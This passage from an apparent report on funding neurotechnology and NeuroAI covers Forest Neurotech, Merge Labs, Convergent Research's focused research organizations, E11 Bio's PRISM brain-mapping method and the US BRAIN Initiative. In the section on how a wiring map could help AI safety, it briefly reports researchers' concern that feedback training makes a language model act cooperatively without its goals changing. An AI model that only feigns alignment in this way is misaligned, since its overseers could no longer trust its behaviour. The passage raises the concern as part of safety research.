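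Three of Merge's six named co-founders had ties to Forest. TechCrunch's *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* names Norman and Aflalo, who came from Forest, and the Caltech researcher Mikhail Shapiro, who had advised it. The others are Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two executives of Tools for Humanity, a company Altman backs. Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell* still listed Norman as Forest's chief executive when Merge launched, so he had roles at both organizations for at least a time.

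Merge's mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". *Merge Labs* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that the company wants interfaces that carry far more information than present ones and that are eventually safe and widely accessible. "Safe" here means that the device would not harm its users' health, and does not refer to whether an AI system pursues the wrong goal.

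OpenAI explains in *Investing in Merge Labs* that it invested because it expects brain-computer interfaces to give people a more direct way to express intent, making technology "more powerful and more useful". One could argue that this would improve safety, because a machine that understands what its user means is less likely to carry out an instruction in a harmful way, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument. A better interface wouldn't make AI safe by itself, since an AI system could understand a person's intention perfectly and still act against it.

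### Did the grants bridge a gap?

Philanthropists justify such grants partly by saying that they support a technology until venture capitalists are willing to fund it. On its face, Forest is an excellent example. Donors paid for a small team, the team got a device to human testing, and investors then put in hundreds of millions of dollars. Convergent Research drew the same conclusion in a statement that Neurotech Futures quotes, writing that Merge's team and initial technical direction "have roots in Forest Neurotech" and that Forest's success had spurred investment on the scale needed for the next stage.

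The funded projects did come before the companies, but there are reasons to doubt that the donors' money was essential. Investors were already enthusiastic about brain interfaces. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) records $4.32 billion in financing and commitments for 31 companies, including $1.24 billion for Neuralink. Science Corporation raised $47 million in 2021, the year it was founded. These figures don't show that investors would have backed ultrasound in 2023, when the method was less proven. Even if investors would not have, the donors filled a gap in funding for one technique rather than for the whole field.

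Merge is also weak evidence of what ordinary investors would do, because OpenAI put money into a company that its own chief executive, Sam Altman, had co-founded. Altman had the means and the contacts to raise a large sum for almost any plausible brain-interface company, with or without a successful nonprofit behind it. Forest probably supplied the people and a tested starting point. Without Forest, it seems likely that Merge would have started later or with a different technical plan, and it is unclear whether it would have started at all.

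By late 2026, early money for ultrasound interfaces was easier to find. *'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million for a device that needs no surgery and will use Butterfly's chips. That is three-quarters of the $18 million Forest's donors gave in its first large round. Perhaps Forest and Merge persuaded investors that the approach could work, or the chips had become good enough. Either way, a donor with $18 million to give now has less reason to choose ultrasound than Fickel did.

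Enigma offers weaker evidence because Metamorphic's finances are not public. Private companies are interested in similar work. According to *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs*, Synchron, a brain-computer interface company that has raised $345 million, is working with the chipmaker Nvidia on foundation models of the brain. But companies like Synchron want models that decode a patient's intended movement and have little reason to pay for recordings of two million neurons in mice watching films, so the argument for funding such basic recordings with grants still looks sound.

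### Open data and safety after investors arrive

Enigma's scientists published the OmniMouse code and promised to release the full dataset within six months of the April 2026 paper, or by about October. The promise covers the recordings in that paper and doesn't bind Metamorphic, which can keep private whatever it records with investors' money.

The paper's main finding gives the company a strong motive to do so. If brain models are limited by data and gain little from being larger, a competitor with the published code and ample computing power still can't catch up without recordings. The data would then be the most valuable thing Metamorphic owned. A language-model company can find much of its training text on the internet, but a company modeling the mouse brain needs data that someone has to record from mice.

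Companies sometimes publish their private work. In June 2026 Aleph released a detailed ultrasound image of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the skull, along with the dataset and all of the processing software. Aleph said others could use the method for strokes, Alzheimer's disease and brain injuries, which it wasn't working on. Companies can share results more easily when they fall outside their main business. It is less clear whether Aleph will be as open with data that lets it read a person's thoughts, if it ever collects any.

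Convergent has promised that Forest and Merge "will continue to partner" and carry forward a shared vision. The quoted passage includes no terms on who will own joint results, what the partners will publish, or whether Forest will get any share of the value it helped create. Those terms matter to donors because they gave money to a nonprofit that was supposed to produce public goods, and some of its founders now also have a stake in a private company that would benefit from keeping things private.

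A donor can require open data in a grant and check whether the grantee complied. It's much harder to require that scientists keep caring about AI safety after they leave for a company, especially when safety was only one of several aims. Amaranth could ask for a specific safety experiment before the grant ends, such as a test of whether Enigma's model makes an image classifier harder to fool. That would at least produce a public result before the people who know the model best leave.

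Merge has a direct connection to a leading AI company, an advantage that Enigma and Forest lacked. OpenAI plans to work with Merge on scientific foundation models, so brain recordings could eventually reach people who train frontier AI systems. Those people could use the recordings to test the roadmap's idea of bringing AI's internal representations closer to human ones. However, OpenAI has said the collaboration is meant to speed up the development of Merge's interfaces.

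## Convergent Research and the focused research organization

Convergent Research, the American nonprofit behind Forest Neurotech and E11 Bio, designs and starts focused research organizations. It has launched 12 since 2021, most of which have nothing to do with the brain.

### The gap between universities and investors

Advocates of FROs often cite DNA sequencing. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick, who founded Convergent, note in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025) that the cost of reading a million DNA base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny over two decades. Cheap sequencing then made possible much research that its developers never expected. The Human Genome Project, a government effort on a scale that is rarely repeated, did much to lower the price. Marblestone and Gamick think science has many smaller gaps like the one cheap sequencing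 filled, and no regular way to fill them.

Universities and investors neglect these gaps for much the same reasons that Marblestone and Payne gave for the neglect of brain maps. The work also tends to need engineers on industry wages and to produce little publishable research. An agency like DARPA can coordinate a large project, but it usually pays separate teams at existing institutions to do one part each, while an FRO puts everyone in one new organization.

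### From brain mapping to a general model

MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation* traces the idea of the focused research organization to conversations among researchers, most of them in Edward Boyden's lab. Marblestone told MIT that he, Sam Rodriques, Andrew Payne and others had tried to start several large brain-mapping projects, and that the experience convinced them nobody was supporting medium-sized engineering teams in science. Rodriques described the concept in his 2019 thesis.

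In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (September 2020), Rodriques and Marblestone urged the next US administration to create FROs. Before the government acted, Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, launched Convergent as the first initiative of a new network. Schmidt Futures put brain mapping first in its list of fields that needed such organizations.

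### How an FRO starts, runs and ends

Convergent first looks for a bottleneck, a missing tool or dataset that holds back many researchers. It runs workshops, commissions papers and invites ideas from anyone. According to Convergent Research's *Get involved*, about $60,000 pays for a workshop and a paper on one area. Marblestone and Gamick estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 gaps that suit an FRO.

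Convergent rejects most proposals because an existing institution could do the work. It turns away scientists who want more money for what their lab already does, and founders who want donations for an ordinary start-up. It has also refused three or four potential FROs because they might harm society.

The next step is to find and prepare founders. In Britain, Convergent received nearly 100 applications for a six-month residency and took five teams, two of which later launched FROs. In its *Call for Focused Research Organizations*, Convergent promised the selected teams mentors, legal and financial training, and a chance to present their plans to a panel of funders. Scientists seldom learn in graduate school how to run a fast-growing organization, so Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience.

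Convergent funds FROs with money from outside donors, not its own. It looks for a potential donor, then helps the founders write a long technical proposal with milestones and a plan for getting the results to users. Outside experts review the proposal. A donor who gives $10 million or more can anchor a new FRO, and others can join with $1 million or more and make their gifts depend on progress. Convergent tries to raise as much of the budget as possible at the start because a fast-moving team has trouble finding money halfway through.

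A typical FRO has 10 to 30 full-time staff and a budget of $20 million to $50 million, and runs for three to seven years. Forest's first $18 million was only slightly below that range, though Neurotech Futures' higher figures made it look like an exception.

Convergent has changed its approach to milestones. Many early proposals copied DARPA contracts, which fix numerical targets years ahead, but Marblestone and Gamick found that research was too unpredictable for this. FROs now keep a fixed long-term goal but revise their near-term plans several times a year, and the team decides at set points whether to continue. Convergent sits on their boards and can push to change strategy or leadership.

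Founders plan from the start for what happens when an FRO ends. Its work may pass to a permanent nonprofit, a government programme or a company. Convergent says academics and nonprofits will keep free use of an FRO's intellectual property for research, whatever happens commercially. That should protect researchers' access to what Forest invented, but it doesn't cover anything Merge Labs develops with its own money.

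### The money and the portfolio

Convergent Research's *About us* puts the total raised since 2021 at almost $400 million, from more than 30 individuals and institutions. That would be just under $40 million for each of the ten American FROs, though some of it presumably pays for Convergent's own staff. The donors include Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Ken Griffin, Fickel, Amaranth, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Wellcome and Open Philanthropy, along with a few public bodies such as the US energy research agency ARPA-E.

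The two newest FROs are British. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) announced £14 million for Meridial and £7 million for Echo Labs in April. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists grants of £15.4 million over 36 months and £7.7 million over 25 months to Convergent's British company. Both grants are exactly 10% larger than the announced awards. The difference may be Convergent's payment for supporting the two teams, since value-added tax in Britain would normally add 20%.

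| FRO | What it works on | Convergent's label |
|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio | Mapping the wiring of whole mammalian brains | Artificial intelligence |
| CHI-FRO | Standard computer models of the human mind | Artificial intelligence |
| Forest Neurotech | Ultrasound technology for the brain | Neuroscience |
| Meridial | Tracking synapses in living animals | British, no label |
| Cultivarium | Making more kinds of microbe usable in the lab | Biology |
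| EvE Bio | Mapping which drugs act on which targets | Biology |
| Imprint | Immune memory and chronic disease | Biology |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Faster protein analysis | Biology |
| [C]Worthy | Measuring carbon removal in the ocean | Climate |
| Dragonfly | Imaging the cosmic web | Astrophysics |
| Lean FRO | Software that checks mathematical proofs | Mathematics |
| Echo Labs | Measuring and forecasting ecosystems | British, no label |

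Convergent Research files only Forest under neuroscience, but three of the ten American FROs study the brain or mind, or four of twelve with Meridial included. Their share of the money is harder to work out because Convergent doesn't publish a budget for each FRO.

### Whether AI safety is an aim

Convergent's mission is to build the basic tools for technological progress, and AI safety is at most a small part of that. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* mentions advancing AI safety in the last of four aims, after cheaper brain maps, molecular data and new therapies. Marblestone and Gamick's 2025 article lists "controlling AI systems" among the problems that future FROs might address, alongside biosecurity and coral reefs. One idea in the British residency was hardware-enabled governance, meaning controls in computer chips that would help enforce rules on AI, but the two FROs ARIA chose to fund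 work on ecosystems and synapses.

Several of Convergent's donors, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also give to AI safety. The donor list doesn't show which FROs each donor funded, so their gifts could have supported anything from brain mapping to climate research.

The interest in safety comes mostly from individuals, above all Marblestone. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he uses Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part learns from experience, much as an artificial network does in training. The steering part is mostly hardwired and sets the goals, priorities and rewards that determine what the learning part learns. Marblestone agrees with Byrnes that some of the most useful ideas for AI alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) will come from understanding how the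 steering part teaches the learning part. If evolution hardwired the steering part, much of its design should be visible in a connectome, such as the maps that Marblestone and Payne asked Congress to fund.

Marblestone made a related argument in December 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked why language models have only a fraction of a person's abilities despite training on far more data than a person ever sees. Marblestone thinks the brain's advantage comes more from its reward functions than from its architecture. This complicates the safety argument, because if reward functions explain both why people care about one another and why they learn so much from so little data, a brain map that reveals them would help a company build a more capable system whether or not the company wanted one that cared about people. Caring and efficient learning might depend on different circuits,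 in which case a funder could pay to study the social circuits first, but nobody will know until someone maps them.

Marblestone's influence at Convergent may now shrink. Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology* includes a November 2026 announcement that he would step down as chief executive on 1 December and become an adviser.

### What FROs have achieved

No FRO has yet met Convergent's own standard of success, a "scaled revolution" across a whole field like the one that followed the Human Genome Project. This is unsurprising, since the oldest FROs are only about five years old.

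The results so far are mostly tools and datasets. In December 2025 Marblestone told the Federation of American Scientists, in *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, that FROs had made protein analysis 27 times more cost-effective, released the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets, and published an atlas of where adding alkaline material to the ocean would remove the most carbon. He also listed Forest's human studies and new methods for mapping brain circuits. These are a founder's claims, made to the organization that had published the original proposal. Still, even half of a 27-fold gain would be large, and other scientists can easily check the published datasets.

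Lean FRO has probably had the most effect on AI. Its software checks mathematical proofs line by line, and AI companies use it to train and test systems that do mathematics. Marblestone partly credits it for start-ups now worth more than $1 billion. Mathematicians already had Lean before the FRO existed, and the donors paid to improve it. The work has mainly benefited AI capabilities, although Marblestone and Gamick hope that AI systems will also use Lean to prove that software is secure.

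There is little evidence about what happens when an FRO ends. Marblestone said in the same interview that a small number had become new nonprofits, which he did not name, and that the first major commercial spin-outs would come soon. Merge Labs launched the following month with two of Forest's founders. Rodriques described the model as "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

### Objections to the model

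An FRO commits a whole organization to one goal, so a poor choice of goal is expensive. In *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*, Reinhardt (2022) criticizes federal science agencies for relying on grants with fixed milestones, which he thinks discourage risky research. He was not writing about FROs, but they also have milestones, and most have a single project. Convergent's looser milestones address part of this criticism. Rodriques goes further and tells funders to accept three separate projects, or a term of three or seven years, if the mission requires it. This flexibility brings an FRO closer to what Reinhardt wants but leaves donors less sure what their money will buy.

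Donors strongly influence which goals Convergent pursues, because it only incubates an idea if someone in its network might fund it. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Launches ‘FRO-casting’ Tournament on Metaculus* describes one attempt at a more systematic method, a public tournament in which forecasters estimated the expected value of FRO proposals in the life sciences.

The FRO model has a drawback for AI safety. Marblestone advises founders to say exactly what they will build and warns them against proposing to investigate a question. A project to develop a cheaper way to map brains fits this advice, but a study of how the brain makes people cooperative does not. A donor who supports an FRO to advance AI safety will therefore nearly always be funding a tool, and someone else will have to fund the research that uses it.

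Convergent's neuroscience work depends on fewer people than its total of more than 30 donors suggests. E11 Bio names four backers: the Schmidts, Fickel, the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation and the Hearst Foundations. Eric Schmidt, Fickel and the Bechtel foundation also funded Forest. If two of them lost interest in neuroscience, Convergent might struggle to start another neuroscience FRO. It is trying to reduce this risk by building relationships with donors who would support its whole portfolio, and by looking for ways to start projects with just enough money to find out whether a full FRO makes sense.

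Each FRO has a committee of experts who advise on who should look after its tools once it closes, and who make introductions. A device with paying customers can move to a company, as Forest's people have shown. A brain-mapping method has fewer buyers, and Marblestone and Gamick give the example of a larger connectome project adopting it. That would require a government or a very rich donor to pay for the larger project.

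### Governments and the FRO

Britain was the first to copy the model. The Entrepreneurs Network's *A New Model for Science* (2022) argued for FROs there, and a government scheme, the Research Ventures Catalyst, later gave initial support to Bind Research, which studies proteins that are hard to target with drugs. ARIA then paid Convergent to run its residency. One of ARIA's two grants runs for three years and the other for about two. Both are well short of the five years that Rodriques and Marblestone first recommended, so Meridial and Echo Labs may have to look for more money early.

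The US government took five years to act on the 2020 proposal. In August 2025 Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed 25 federally funded "X-Labs". The American Institute of Physics reports that each would get $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, or $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion for all 25. The National Science Foundation announced a pilot that December and launched it as NSF X-Labs in May 2026, promising $1.5 billion over ten years. That is less than the cheapest version of Watney's plan, but at $150 million a year it is nearly twice the rate at which Convergent has raised money.

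Like FROs, X-Labs are independent teams with milestones, but NSF wants them to go beyond publications and datasets and produce "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment". Rodriques, by contrast, had advised that the money would make the most difference in work that is free for everyone to use or far from commercial. An open brain map would fit his advice much better than NSF's goal.

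Neuroscience isn't among the five topics for 2026 either. The first two were scientific instruments and quantum systems. In September, NSF added AI for physical systems and previewed two more, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". A team building a new kind of brain microscope could perhaps have applied under the instruments topic.

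## E11 Bio: cheaper maps of brain wiring

E11 Bio, a focused research organization in Alameda, California, wants to make it about 100 times cheaper to map the wiring of a whole mammalian brain. Andrew Payne and Todd Huffman founded it in 2021. Its technology, PRISM, gives neurons protein labels that software can use to tell them apart.

### Why one mouse brain would cost billions

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron. Fruit flies are the largest animals with complete maps. *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents the latest one, which covers a male's brain and central nervous system. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, while a mouse's has about 70 million.

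Researchers usually map brain wiring by cutting tissue into extremely thin slices and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. Software then stacks the images and traces every neuron through them. It often splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two neurons into one, and proofreaders have to fix these errors. The MICrONS map covers a cubic millimetre of mouse brain and, according to Princeton University (2025), contains more than half a billion connections. Correcting about 1,500 of its neurons took more than a million edits, or roughly 700 per neuron.

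*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British medical charity Wellcome, estimates that mapping a whole mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years of proofreading. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the report's cost estimates as $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. The proofreading estimate works out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, a plausible cost for a trained worker.

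On these figures, proofreading accounts for at least 96% of the combined cost. E11's summary of the same report adds about $800 million for the software tracing, which would lower the share to between 86% and 95%. The summary also puts proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years. That would come to $14 billion to $30 billion, but the summary gives the total as $7 billion to $21 billion.

The job could take much more labor than Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years, which works out to about three hours per neuron, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. Schons writes that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours per neuron, the job would take 1.4 million person-years.

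Damaged slices are another obstacle, because a missing slice interrupts the tracing of every neuron that passes through it. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, say that nobody has traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions. Mapping a whole mouse brain would require doing this about 500 times.

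### How PRISM works

Payne and his co-authors compare tracing neurons in grey images to following routes on a black-and-white subway map. PRISM adds the colours in four steps.

**Labelling.** The team made 18 versions of a fluorescent protein that fills neurons, and attached a different short tag to each. They packed the gene for each version into a harmless virus and injected a mixture of the viruses into a mouse's brain. Several viruses infect each neuron at random, so different neurons make different combinations of tags. Each tag is either present or absent, which gives 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 possible combinations, called barcodes. Earlier methods with about seven fluorescent colours allow only 2<sup>7</sup> = 128. Barcodes made of RNA offer far more variety, but they don't fill the cell, so they can't show its shape.

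**Expansion.** At least three weeks later, the team removed the brain, sliced it and soaked the slices in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. The gel swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly to five times its size in each direction. Light microscopes normally can't resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres. After expansion, each three-dimensional pixel covers 35 × 35 × 80 nanometres of the original tissue, fine enough to show axons and the spines where many synapses form.

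**Staining.** The team added antibodies that stick to particular tags and glow under the microscope. A microscope can distinguish only a few colours at once, so they stained a few tags, took images, stripped off the antibodies with hot detergent and started again. After 12 rounds of imaging they had 23 channels, one for each of the 18 tags and five for proteins found at synapses. They stained one tag repeatedly to line up the images from different rounds.

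To trace neurons, software uses each cell's shape and barcode to decide whether neighbouring pixels belong to the same cell. The team tuned it to split neurons rather than merge them when the evidence is unclear, because a wrong merge mixes up the barcodes. Pieces of a split neuron still share a barcode, so a second program can join nearby pieces whose barcodes match. This "self-correcting" step is meant to replace much of the human proofreading.

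### What the pilot achieved

Park, Sheridan and colleagues reported the first full test in September 2025, in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*. They imaged about 10 million cubic microns of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory. With the barcodes, the software could follow a labelled neuron about eight times as far before making an error as it could with a single colour.

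The eightfold figure combines two gains. Using barcodes in the initial tracing raised the average error-free distance from 4.6% to 18% of the maximum possible, about a fourfold improvement. Joining matching pieces afterwards provided the rest. In one small region, this second step raised the distance from 45% to 61% of the maximum, only about a third, so the eightfold figure presumably comes from a different comparison.

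The number of corrections better indicates the cost of proofreading. In the test, the first step roughly halved it, from 1,466 to 690. Payne and colleagues report that the second step improved every accuracy measure by another two to four times, so the total reduction might be four- to eightfold. Even if Wellcome's figures fell eightfold, proofreading would still cost $0.9 billion to $2.6 billion. The baseline was also a one-colour version of the same images, so the results don't show how PRISM performs against the best software for electron microscopy.

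The team's claim of more than 750 times the label diversity of multicolour methods rests partly on simulation. It compares the 128 combinations of seven colours with the roughly 100,000 barcodes simulated for an injection that reaches a million cells. The pilot contained 131 different barcodes. Tracing depends more on how many neurons a sample can hold before too many of them share a barcode. Park and colleagues calculate that half the cells would still have a unique barcode in a group of about 5,000 with PRISM, compared with about 80 with seven colours, which is still a large improvement at 64-fold.

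The pilot also left out many neurons. Of the 298 cell bodies in the volume, only 146 had any tags, and 80% of those had a unique barcode. PRISM can't yet trace the untagged half, so the result is a map of selected neurons rather than a connectome. The software found about 9 million synapses, but the team counted synapses per cell in detail for only six proofread neurons. The team tested reconnecting neurons across large gaps on simulated gaps, not on data with slices actually missing.

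E11 has made the method easy for other laboratories to try. Academic and nonprofit researchers can order the DNA for the tags, and the code and images are online. The barcodes could be useful well before anyone maps a whole brain, for example to study where a few thousand chosen neurons send their axons.

### How far away a whole mouse brain is

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. The pilot covered 0.01 cubic millimetres, so a complete map would have to be 50,000 times larger. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes E11's plan to increase both the imaged volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold each year. Payne had already shown images from the pilot when he published the plan in December 2024. At the planned pace, a 50,000-fold increase takes 4.7 years, which is consistent with his forecast of a mouse connectome within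 five years.

E11 appears to be behind schedule. Payne expected to publish the methods in early 2025, but the paper appeared in late September. He planned for E11 to reach about 0.1 cubic millimetres by the end of 2025 and a full cubic millimetre by the end of 2026. The project's main web page, *PRISM Technology*, still featured the 2025 pilot in August 2026. If the tenfold yearly growth began in December 2026, E11 would reach a whole brain around August 2031. To meet the original deadline of December 2029, its datasets would have to grow about 37-fold a year. E11 may have larger datasets that it hasn't released, in which case the delay is smaller.

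The barcodes also need more tags. Each new tag doubles the number of combinations, so a tenfold increase takes between three and four extra tags. Park and colleagues suggest that 30 tags could label every cell in the mouse brain uniquely. Thirty tags give about 1.07 billion combinations, or 15 for each neuron. But neurons pick up tags at random, so even if every combination were equally likely, about 6% of the neurons, more than 4 million, would share a barcode with another neuron. The software can tolerate some shared barcodes because it compares only pieces that are close together.

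Data storage is another problem. The New York Times (2025) reported that the MICrONS cubic millimetre produced 1.6 petabytes of data. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of a whole mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so he wants software to compress the images as they arrive. That would save money, but researchers who suspected a mistake might be unable to check the original images.

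### Competing methods and falling estimates

To reach its goal, E11 would need to reduce proofreading much more than the pilot did. The target is $100 million for a mouse connectome, according to Balwit's *Barcoding Brains*, a 2025 feature whose reporting Convergent supported. Payne expects light microscopy to cut imaging costs tenfold and better software to cut the cost of automatic tracing by a factor of 10 to 100. Those savings would leave at most about $70 million for proofreading, which is 100 to 300 times less than Wellcome's estimate.

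Google's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, may already have gone further towards that than PRISM has. It learned what real neurons look like from thousands of human-checked examples, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, which would reduce Wellcome's range to between $90 million and $260 million. But he also gives its speed as about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. If those are hours of human work, a mouse brain would still take about 3,700 person-years, which is only a 27-fold reduction.

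PATHFINDER works on grey images without injected tags, which weakens the case E11 made to its donors. By 2026 it looked as if better software might solve much of the proofreading problem alone, though when E11 started it was reasonable to think that software would need extra biological information. PRISM still has advantages, because barcodes can bridge missing tissue and antibodies can show which molecules are at each synapse. Park and colleagues suggest combining the barcodes with shape-based tools such as PATHFINDER, which now seems better than using them to compete with those tools.

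LICONN, another light-microscopy method, was developed outside E11 and expands tissue 16-fold. HigherGov, a database of US government awards, lists a federal grant to test whether LICONN can expand a region larger than a cubic millimetre, about ten times the largest volume anyone had managed. E11 hopes to combine PRISM with LICONN to trace untagged neurons as well.

In Britain, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a 2024 award to a team that wants to map complete vertebrate and mammalian brains. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) covers a project by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind a fruit fly connectome. Bock wants to make his fast imaging method available across biology.

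Estimates of the cost of a connectome now differ enormously, mainly because they make different assumptions about proofreading.

| Brain | Estimated cost | Main assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | $7 billion to $21 billion | Electron microscopy with human proofreading | Wellcome's report, as given by Schons |
| Mouse | $100 million | PRISM works at full scale | Balwit |
| Mouse | $100 million to a few hundred million | Software does nearly all the proofreading | Schons |
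| Mouse | About $30 million | New microscopes, barcodes and software all work | Marblestone and Payne |
| Human | $20 trillion to $59 trillion | Electron microscopy with human proofreading | The 2024 NeuroAI safety roadmap |
| Human | About $100 billion for the first | Automated proofreading, at 1,000 times the mouse cost | Schons |
| Human | $10 billion to $20 billion | Thousands of electron microscopes and automated tracing | Moritz Helmstaedter, as given by Neurotech Futures |

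Helmstaedter, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, set out his plan in *How to obtain a complete human connectome at synaptic resolution* (2026). He would divide a donated brain into about 50,000 blocks and image them over 5 to 10 years. His cost estimate is lower than Schons's even though he would use electron microscopes, so the choice of microscope doesn't explain the gap between the low and high estimates.

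The lowest mouse estimates depend on technology that nobody has used on a whole brain. Marblestone and Payne told Congress that the technology was ready and that a new organization could use it to finish a mouse connectome by the end of its second year. The organization's first-year pilot would cover ten cubic millimetres, 1,000 times as much tissue as PRISM's. The proposal came out in August 2025, a few weeks before the PRISM paper, and its schedule is much faster than the one E11 had set.

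### Who pays for E11

The paper lists only four private backers for E11 itself: the Schmidts, Fickel, and the Bechtel and Hearst foundations. E11's partners had both public and private funding. The Francis Crick Institute in London, which helped lead the imaging, acknowledges the UK Medical Research Council, Cancer Research UK and Wellcome, among others. Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT lists several grants from the US National Institutes of Health, along with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

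E11 hasn't published its budget, but it can be roughly estimated from the size of its team. Eighteen of the paper's 27 authors list E11 as an affiliation. If each cost $300,000 a year including laboratory expenses, five years of work would cost $27 million, which is within Convergent's usual range for an FRO.

Even $50 million, the top of that range, is less than 1% of what Wellcome expected proofreading to cost. But nobody had agreed to spend $7 billion on a mouse connectome, so much of the saving is hypothetical. If someone were going to map a mouse brain anyway, E11 would be worth funding even with a fairly small chance of success. As it is, the real benefit would be a map that might otherwise never exist, and its value depends on what researchers could learn from it.

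### How a wiring map could help AI safety

Companies train language models partly on people's approval or disapproval of their answers. Marblestone and Payne worry that this changes how a model behaves without changing its internal goals, much as a sociopath can learn to act cooperatively without caring about anyone. Mammals, by contrast, have several reward circuits that sometimes compete, which helps restrain short-term impulses. With a map of those circuits, AI developers could try using several reward signals that limit one another in a similar way.

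Most of the reward wiring lies deep in the brain, outside the areas covered by existing maps of mouse cortex and by PRISM's pilot in the hippocampus. A donor interested mainly in safety might therefore pay E11 to map the hypothalamus and brainstem first. This would cost less than mapping a whole brain and would test the idea sooner, but it would miss long connections to the areas that do most of the learning.

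Balwit points to experiments in which AI models became harder to fool after being trained with brain data. The experiments are weak support for connectomics because they used recordings of neural activity, which a wiring map doesn't contain.

### What the map leaves out

Connection strengths are hard to recover from images. Balwit quotes a comment by Mineault that "we can't always infer the strength of a connection from its static shape." PRISM can help a little, since its stains distinguish synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it and show how large some synapses are, but this is only indirect evidence of strength.

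Work on fruit flies suggests that researchers can sometimes fill in the missing connection strengths. A team from the Janelia Research Campus and the University of Tübingen built a model of the fly's visual system using the real wiring of about 45,000 neurons. They left the connection strengths adjustable and trained the model to detect motion in videos. After training, its artificial neurons responded similarly to the real neurons that scientists had recorded in flies.

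This is the best evidence that a wiring map can reveal how a circuit works, but the team already knew that the circuit detects motion. Researchers studying the circuits behind bonding or cooperation couldn't train a model in the same way, because they would still be trying to find out what those circuits reward. They would probably also need recordings from living animals.

Wiring maps also miss the peptides and hormones that neurons release, which can affect distant cells without a synapse between them. BlueSci, a Cambridge science magazine, describes a map of peptide signals in the worm *C. elegans* that has ten times as many links as the worm's synaptic wiring. This omission is especially serious for safety because hormones such as oxytocin influence bonding and parental care. PRISM could in principle stain for the receptors that detect these chemicals, but each receptor would need a suitable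 antibody and more imaging time.

A connectome also comes from dead tissue, so it can't show how connections change as an animal learns. Researchers who want to copy how reward circuits shape learning would need the rules for those changes. Schons lists these rules among the parts a convincing brain emulation would require, along with hormones and some cells other than neurons.

Schons first studied brain emulation because he hoped it would make advanced AI safer. After a year of research, he was more optimistic about mapping brains but less sure about the safety benefit, because AI was advancing quickly. He now gives more weight to uses in medicine and basic science.

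### How much E11 cares about safety

AI safety is one of several aims at E11 and the last of the four that Convergent Research lists. E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* describes the organization's mission, without mentioning AI, as making connectomics possible for whole mammalian brains through cheaper and more accessible technology. Payne's 2024 plan mentions safety in the same sentence as two AI capabilities, continued learning and lower energy use. The PRISM paper suggests uses in gene therapy, cell therapy and the study of synapses, but not in AI safety.

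Payne has shown more interest in safety than E11's mission statement suggests, since he signed the 2024 roadmap and co-wrote the proposal to Congress. He also has a personal reason to care about medicine, because two of his grandparents died of neurodegenerative diseases during his doctorate. He told Balwit that brain maps matter because they can help scientists find new treatments.

E11 is also looking for partners who want to use connectomes to build more human-like AI. Under its licence, anyone, including companies, can use the published images if they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms.

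## The US BRAIN Initiative

The BRAIN Initiative is the US government's main programme for developing tools to study the brain. It has received more than $4 billion through the National Institutes of Health (NIH) since 2014, over ten times what Convergent Research has raised for all its FROs. AI safety isn't one of its aims, but its grants have paid for many of the brain maps and instruments that privately funded NeuroAI projects use, and for training many of the people who work on them.

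President Barack Obama announced the initiative in 2013. NIH, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA took part from the start, and IARPA joined later. Each agency funds its own projects. Ten of NIH's 27 institutes and centres jointly run its share, including those for neurology, mental health, ageing and eye research. The usually quoted budget figures cover only NIH.

### Two streams of money

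Congress funds the NIH programme in two ways, which NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains. The base budget is a set of items in the yearly budgets of the ten institutes. The rest comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that promised extra money every year from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2026, in amounts fixed in advance. (A US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.)

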